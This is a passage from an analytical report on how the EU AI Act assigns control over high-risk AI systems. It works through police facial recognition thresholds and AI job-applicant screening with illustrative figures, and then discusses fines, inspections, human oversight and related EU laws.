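Control by context can make up for a badly chosen threshold. If the police lowered the threshold to 45, they could expect 46 false alerts, but only 4.6 with a watchlist of 1,800 photographs, which is fewer than at the start. A strict court order therefore protects passers-by even if the provider's instructions on the threshold are poor.

Officers see only the faces that trigger an alert, so their checks cannot catch a suspect the system misses. A better threshold or more careful officers also cannot make up for scanning too many people. In the grid, only the judge's limits on place and hours address that harm.

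### Screening job applicants: harms and grid

The figures in this example are illustrative. A private logistics company receives 12,000 applications in a year and buys a tool to screen them. The tool rejects 10,000 and shortlists 2,000 for the company's recruiters.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide the screening of job applicants into five stages. Software extracts facts from the CV, converts them into numbers, scores the match with the job description and draws up a shortlist, and then a person makes the final decision. That human decision does little for applicants whom the tool has left off the shortlist, because the recruiters may never read their applications.

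The main harm is that a suitable person loses the chance of a job and never learns why. The tool may also reject one group more often than another, or reject everyone whose CV it cannot read properly. Shortlisting an unsuitable applicant is a smaller problem, since the interview should reveal the mistake.

| Kind of control | Phase | Provider (software company) | Deployer (employer) | Overseer (recruiter) |
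|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control by design** | Design | Test accuracy before sale | Empty | Empty |
| | Deployment | State the tested accuracy | Set the cut-off as instructed | Empty |
| | Use | Keep accuracy consistent | Empty | Empty |
| **Control by context** | Design | Use data suited to the jobs and countries named | Empty | Empty |
| | Deployment | State the intended purpose and known risks | Follow the instructions; tell the people affected | Empty |
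| | Use | Analyse performance data | Keep the applications relevant and representative, where controlled | Decide not to use the tool for an applicant |
| **Control in use** | Design | Let recruiters interpret and reverse a rejection | Empty | Understand the tool's limits |
| | Deployment | Describe how to review rejections | Assign and support trained recruiters | Have the authority to reverse a rejection |
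| | Use | Analyse reported problems | Monitor, keep logs, suspend if there is a risk | Notice wrong rejections and reverse them |

### Which context duties reach the employer

The employer must follow the instructions and keep the input data suitable as far as it controls them. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them, as Article 26(11), in the European Commission's text, requires for Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people. Article 26(7) adds a duty to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before an employer uses a high-risk system at the workplace. That would clearly cover staff who apply for an internal promotion, but outside applicants are not yet workers and have to rely on Article 26(11).

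These notices help people complain. Punzi and colleagues point out that Article 86 also gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation from the deployer. Neither the notices nor this right limits where or on whom the employer may use the tool.

The duties that would make the logistics company consider its setting do not apply to it. It does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service. It also needs no authorisation from a judge or anyone else, and the ban in Article 26(8) on using unregistered systems binds only public authorities.

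### What 20 hours of checking can catch

If a recruiter spends two minutes on each application, reviewing all 12,000 would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, which the company bought the tool to avoid. Reviewing a random sample of 5%, or 600 applications, would take 20 hours.

Suppose 3% of the tool's rejections are wrong, so 300 suitable people are turned down. The sample will contain about 500 rejections, about 15 of them wrong. Even if the recruiter recognises all 15, which is optimistic at two minutes per application, 285 wrong rejections remain. Drawing all 600 applications from the rejected pile would take the same 20 hours and raise the number found from 15 to 18.

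The sample is much more useful for estimating the tool's error rate than for finding applicants who were wrongly rejected. With 15 wrong rejections out of 500, the estimated error rate is 3%, plus or minus about 1.5 percentage points. The employer then knows it has probably rejected between 150 and 450 people wrongly, and can decide whether to trust the tool.

A recruiter who checks the sample can miss a rare fault. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting facts from CVs is difficult because their layouts vary so much. Suppose the tool fails to read the work history of 40 applicants who used a two-column layout. The sample has a 13% chance of containing none of them and a 27% chance of containing exactly one, in which case the recruiter will probably assume the error is isolated.

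The sample is also a weak test for discrimination. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are over 55 and the tool rejects 900 of them. If 6% of those rejections are wrong, compared with 2.7% for everyone else, the sample would contain about 3 wrong rejections out of 45 for the older group and 12 out of 455 for the rest. With so few wrong rejections, the difference could easily be due to chance.

But the employer does not need a sample for this, because it has the outcomes for all 12,000 people. If it knows their ages, it can calculate that the tool rejected 90% of the older applicants and 83% of the others. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference. The count does not prove that the rejections were wrong, but the recruiter can do it in minutes and use it to decide which rejections to review.

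### Making up for the missing context controls

Because the context duties are empty, the employer depends on control by design and in use. It could strengthen control in use by deciding in advance how to respond to a bad sample. For example, it could hold back all rejection letters, check its 500 sampled rejections, and review every application if at least ten are wrong. This rule would trigger the full review about 93% of the time if the true error rate were 3%, and about 3% of the time if it were 1%. The employer would spend 20 hours in a year without a full review and a little over 400 in a year with one. The Act does not explicitly require such a rule.

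A design control would deal better with the unreadable CVs. The provider could stop the tool from rejecting anyone whose work history it cannot extract, and send those applications to a recruiter. If extraction failed for 4% of applicants, the recruiter would have 480 more applications to read, which would take 16 hours. All 40 applications with the two-column layout would reach the recruiter, provided the tool detected that something was missing.

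The employer probably cannot build this itself, and the provider may not be able to explain the fault. Punzi and colleagues examine tools that rely on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of such a tool may be unable to get the technical information it needs from that company, which makes the tool harder for the employer to oversee.

### Comparing the two grids

The two grids differ mainly in control by context. The provider's column and the rows for control in use are almost the same in both. The Act itself limits the purposes for which police may run a search, and it requires a judge or independent authority to set the place, the hours and the people sought. An employer faces corresponding limits only if the provider writes them into the intended purpose and the instructions.

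There are good reasons to be stricter with the police than with employers. The police can detain people, and they scan passers-by who never agreed to take part, whereas applicants at least chose to apply. Employers are also subject to discrimination and data protection law.

Still, job screening produces far more errors in these examples. In the first, the police wrongly stop four or five people in a day, and those people know it has happened. In the second, 300 people wrongly lose the chance of a job, and hardly any of them will find out. The 300 is invented, so the comparison proves nothing about real employers, but even an error rate of 0.3% would affect 30 people.

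### Signs that a control exists only on paper

For live facial recognition, an auditor should start by checking where the threshold came from. Campaigners noticed that Essex Police had promised to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. As Biometric Update explains, that figure came from a laboratory test of NEC's software, but Essex was using Corsight's, and a threshold on one product's scale does not apply to another's. The force has since paused its deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias, and the laboratory has tested Corsight's software.

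Other warning signs for the police are:

- The force has only ever relied on laboratory figures or the supplier's own evidence, and has never tested how many people the system misses on its own streets.
- The rule on places excludes hardly anywhere. In the London case, the claimants argued that the police could choose virtually any busy area. The force won, as the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports, but a lawful rule can still be a loose one. An auditor could ask to see applications that a senior officer or judge refused.
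- The watchlist is the same from one deployment to the next, although the orders name different people.
- Officers have never dismissed an alert, or they cannot say what one proves. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays an inspectorate's finding that some investigators did not know that matches from recorded images were only intelligence and needed further enquiries.

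Some of these weaknesses are common. The UK's data protection regulator made 107 recommendations to five police forces after auditing their facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* lists senior oversight, training and record keeping among the areas that needed improvement.

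At the employer, the clock is a good place to begin. If the log shows that a recruiter reviewed the sample of 600 applications in two hours, each one got 12 seconds. The auditor should also be suspicious if:

- the sample comes only from the shortlist, where there are no wrong rejections to find;
- recruiters see the tool's score before they form their own view;
- rejection emails go out automatically before anyone has checked the sample;
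- nobody has written down how many errors would make the company stop using the tool;
- the instructions describe a tool for warehouse jobs, and the company has also used it to hire accountants.

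## Judging which kind of control is thin

A kind of control is thin if the AI Act has no duty for it, or only a duty that is narrow, vague, unchecked or hard to enforce. Counting cells in the grid does not show which kind of control the Act covers poorly, because an empty cell may be harmless and the duty in a filled cell may change little.

### Six questions about each kind

| Question | Control by design | Control by context | Control in use |
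|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty? | Yes, to reduce risks, test the system and make oversight possible; none specifically to limit its scope or duration | Yes, to describe the setting and follow the description; rarely to restrict the setting | Yes, to assign overseers, monitor, report and suspend |
| On whom? | Provider | Provider describes, deployer follows | Deployer, with tools from the provider |
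| For which systems? | All high-risk systems | Instructions and input data: all high-risk systems; impact assessment: some deployers of Annex III systems; outside authorisation: police facial recognition | All high-risk systems |
| Result or arrangement? | A result, in open terms such as "appropriate" accuracy | Suitable input data are a result; the impact assessment is an arrangement | An arrangement, on the plainest reading |
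| Checked before use? | Mostly by the provider itself | By a judge or independent authority, for police only | No |
| Highest fine set by the Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same for instructions and input data; none for the impact assessment; €35 million or 7% for unlawful live facial recognition | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Whether a duty exists should count most. A court can make a vague duty more precise, and an authority can start checking an unchecked one, but neither can enforce a duty that is not in the law. Outside policing, control by context is the thinnest of the three by this measure. Control in use comes next, because its duties cover every high-risk system but may require only an arrangement. Control by design has the firmest duties, apart from the missing limits on scope and duration. The order is different for live facial recognition, because there the Act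 is strictest on context.

### What a breach costs

Article 99 sets ceilings for fines, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. For a bank with an annual turnover of €2 billion, they work out like this:

| Breach | Ceiling in the Act | Ceiling for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
| Duties of providers (Article 16) and deployers (Article 26) | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
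| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Missing impact assessment (Article 27) | None | Depends on the country |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A lender with a turnover of €5 million would therefore pay at most €150,000 for a breach of Article 26. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the design duties.

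The Act sets no ceiling on fines for breaching Article 27. Article 99(1) leaves the penalty to national law, which must provide "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any breach of the Act. One country could set a heavy fine for skipping the assessment, while another could begin with a warning. If a bank skips the assessment and then tells the authority it did one, the EU's 1% ceiling applies only to the fine for the false answer.

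There are two exceptions. First, police may use live facial recognition only if they have completed the assessment, so a force that skips it is arguably engaging in a banned practice and subject to the highest maximum fine, though each country decides how far it fines its own public authorities. Second, the Digital Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine breaches of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out, but it has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A technology company that marks exams with its own model at its own private university could therefore be fined up to 3% of turnover for a missing assessment, while an independent university that bought the same system would face only national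 penalties.

### What an authority can inspect at a deployer

Market surveillance began as a way to find unsafe products in shops and warehouses. Article 74 extends the EU's general rules on it, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to every party with duties under the AI Act, including deployers. An authority can inspect a bank without notice, enter its business premises and require it to hand over documents and data. It could ask for the logs, the loan officers' training records, the instructions for use and the impact assessment. It would normally go to the provider for the training data and, as a last resort, the source code.

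The market surveillance authority for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. Financial supervisors know how to examine credit models, but they may overlook wrongly refused applicants for the same reason as the bank's own risk managers. If the supervisor finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. An equality body can also request documents on its own initiative, and since the Omnibus it makes that request to the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask for a technical test.

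Nobody has inspected a bank under Article 26, because its duties do not apply yet. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 18 November national representatives compared their experiences of market surveillance.

A supervisor can establish how long the bank's officers had for each application much more easily than whether they catch wrong scores. Suppose one score in 200 is wrong. A supervisor that reassesses 300 scores can expect to find one or two wrong ones, and has a 22% chance of finding none. To find about 30, it would have to reassess 6,000 scores, which takes 300 hours at three minutes each. But it could establish in an afternoon that officers had 68 seconds per application. Supervisors will therefore probably enforce the arrangement, whatever the courts decide about results.

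If the authority finds a breach, it can order the party responsible to correct it within at most 15 working days. If the party does not correct it, the authority can restrict sales of the system or have it recalled, which can include disabling it at the bank. When the authority reports such a measure to other countries, it must say in particular whether the cause was a banned practice, a defect in the system, a faulty standard or a breach of the transparency rules. The list does not include a deployer's use of a sound system in the wrong setting.

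Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system compliant but still dangerous can order the provider or another responsible party to remove the risk. The authority could use this power where a cell in the grid is empty, but only after it has noticed the danger.

### Product safety law and the missing setting

The argument that control by context is thin goes back to the Commission's 2021 proposal. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Edwards (2022) traced many of the proposal's faults to its origins in product safety law. Unlike a toaster, which is finished when it leaves the factory, an AI system passes through several hands and affects different people in different places. Yet the proposal put most of the duties on the provider and gave affected people almost no role.

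Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius also identified product safety law as the draft Act's model in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). But they were particularly worried about providers assessing themselves and private standards bodies in effect writing the rules. Their criticism therefore supports the view that control by design is thin at least as much as the view that control by context is.

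The final Act of 2024 dealt with part of this. It required deployers to assign competent overseers and inform affected people, required some of them to carry out an impact assessment, and added a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the deployer, public or private, as an essential addressee of the law alongside the provider. These additions are a reasonable answer to the complaint that deployers had too little to do. They do less about control by context, because few of them concern the setting in which a system is used, and the 2026 amendments did not extend the impact assessment to more deployers.

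A gap also remains between the provider's duties and the deployer's. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the provider is responsible only for reasonably foreseeable applications, while the deployer must keep to the intended purpose. If a campaign at universities changes the mix of a bank's applicants, each party could say that it had met its duties.

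Deployers may also overlook the impact assessment, the one duty that would make them think about the setting in which they use a system. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined online tools that organisations use to find out which parts of the Act apply to them. Six covered the provider's duties in Article 16 and five covered the deployer's duties in Article 26, but only three covered the impact assessment.

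The main reply, that many deployers cannot choose whom they serve, holds for hospitals and benefits offices but not for private employers.

### Oversight that nobody has to prove

Critics who consider control in use the weak part start from what people can do. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, called the proposal's oversight requirement the first general and sharply worded one in European law, and examined who must oversee what, and when. The proposal offered little detail on who, because it did not require deployers to assign people with particular skills, a requirement that Article 26(2) of the final Act now includes.

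Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, objected that overseers are unreliable because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. The final Act requires competence, but it does not mention incentives, such as those of a loan officer whose performance appraisal depends on speed.

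Johannes Walter's policy brief *Human oversight done right* went further. It called for Article 14 to acknowledge that people often cannot judge an algorithm's recommendations, and for empirical tests of whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harm. The final article does not explicitly require such a test, so this criticism still applies.

Baum and Laux think that well-implemented oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human in the loop that data protection law seems to require. But they accept that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody can say what is "safe enough".

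The weakness is easier to repair than the one in control by context, because the bank already has a duty, an authority that can inspect it and a possible fine of €60 million. There is no measure of success, but a court or the Commission could partly supply one without a new law.

### Open requirements and self-assessment

The case against control by design is that its requirements are open-ended and most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. AI agents strengthen this case. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by the non-profit Future Society, which concluded that the technical standards being written "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

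The EU has regulated machinery in this way for decades, and a requirement still applies when its standard is late. The authority can demand all the provider's documentation and test data, while the Act does not expressly grant it as much access to any deployer's work. However, nobody has a figure for how many wrong refusals an overseer may miss, whereas a machinery standard can give the safe distance between a hand and a blade in millimetres.

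Most of control by design is not thin in the way that control by context is, because its requirements are open rather than missing, which is a smaller defect. The exception is a limit on scope or duration, which control by design lacks.

### Whether other laws fill the gaps

A bank's lawyer might reply that no layer is thin, because the AI Act is only one of the laws that apply. For AI agents alone, Nannini and colleagues count eight other EU laws that may apply. Article 2 of the Act also leaves data protection and consumer law largely untouched.

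Data protection law does the most to control the context of use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment for profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, and it makes no exception for private employers. The logistics company that screens 12,000 applicants would almost certainly have to do one. Skipping it can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whereas the AI Act sets no EU ceiling on fines for skipping its newer fundamental rights impact assessment. But the GDPR starts from the processing of personal data, not the setting in which an organisation uses a system.

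The company's tool also rejects 10,000 people, possibly without a recruiter reading their applications. These rejections are probably solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, applicants can usually demand that a person intervene. This right strengthens control in use, but mainly for applicants who realise what happened and object.

Labour law can regulate the setting more closely than the AI Act, which allows countries to give workers stronger protection. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms such as delivery apps to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. If a platform finds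 a high risk of discrimination, it must act, if appropriate by changing the system or stopping its use. Article 26 of the AI Act requires no such regular evaluation, but the directive covers only people who work through platforms.

Under equality law, careful arrangements are no defence if the outcome is unlawful discrimination. An older applicant who could show that the tool rejected 90% of people over 55 and 83% of everyone else might shift the burden of proof to the employer, but would first have to get those figures. Coverage also varies, since EU directives prohibit age discrimination in employment but not in lending.

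Product liability law helps least in these cases. The revised directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured by a surgical robot could claim compensation, but someone whose only harm is a refused loan could not. In 2024, Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, criticised the EU's liability proposals for focusing on material harm and overlooking bias and financial loss.

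These laws make the bank and the employer more accountable than the AI Act does alone, and they cover much of what Article 27 leaves out. But most of them work after someone has been harmed and complained, and a person who never learns that software rejected their application is unlikely to complain.

### Whether the weapons framework creates the gap

The finding about context could also result from using the SIPRI–ICRC framework, which assumes that a state buys, tests and uses a weapon under one command. In a commercial market, it can make sense to give a task to whoever does it most cheaply, so an empty cell in the bank's column may only mean that the software company does the work for all its customers.

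The framework also assumes lethal force, which justifies more caution before use than a refused loan does. It further assumes that an army can sometimes keep people away, which a lender cannot do with loan applicants.

One way to test the objection is to remove the row for control by context and sort its contents by party. The intended purpose then belongs with the provider's design work, and the input data with the deployer's use of the system. The bank can no longer be criticised for lacking anything like an exclusion zone, or for not forming a judgement about every score, which is a demand that comes from the rules on attacks. The missing time limit also matters less, because a bank can switch off its software at any time, whereas an army may be unable to recall a weapon it has launched.

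Other findings survive, because they do not depend on how the controls are sorted:

- No article explicitly requires a deployer to test a system on its own applicants or patients before first use.
- Nobody has to decide at regular intervals whether to go on using it.
- A bank that scores a few hundred people needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, and a private employer that screens 12,000 usually does not.
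- Deployers do not explicitly have to show that their overseers catch errors.

EU law provides the comparisons for most of these, in its rules on police facial recognition, driverless vehicles and delivery platforms. Laux and Walter drew their conclusions about overseers from research on human behaviour, without reference to weapons.

The objection is right about the degree of control, and it defeats the argument that a bank needs as much as an army. But it does not explain why a private employer should have to consider its setting less carefully than a bank does.

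### What the Commission's guidelines could still settle

Some of the weak duties may become clearer through guidelines that the Commission has promised for 2026, as reported in MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The full list, which the European Office of Cyprus reproduces, includes separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and responsibilities along the value chain.

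By early December 2026, none of these three seems to have appeared, even as a draft. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) said only that guidelines on requirements and obligations would follow. In June, Schnurr described the value-chain guidelines as still in development. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government page, mentions a consultation on the high-risk requirements that ended on 23 June, but this is probably a mix-up with the classification draft, which was open for comment then. Article 96 sets no deadline for any of the three.

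If they come, they could fill or sharpen these cells:

- **High-risk requirements:** control by design, in the design phase. The Commission could say when a known weakness obliges the provider to build in a limit, such as the €50,000 ceiling on loans. It could also explain what "effectively" means in Article 14.
- **Obligations of providers and deployers:** control by context and control in use, in the deployment and use phases. The guidelines could say how far a bank's applicants may differ from the test data before the bank has to act, how much time an overseer needs, and what should trigger a suspension.
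- **Value chain:** control by context, in the deployment phase. The Commission could settle whether a bank that moves from consumer loans to mortgages becomes a provider. Schnurr wants responsibility to follow those best placed to manage a risk, and suggests voluntary model contract terms to help the parties share information.

The guidelines will not bind courts, but member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties, so a bank that ignores a recommended caseload could find it harder to defend itself. Only an amendment to the Act could require private employers to do an impact assessment, set an EU ceiling for fines under Article 27 or introduce an outside check before first use.
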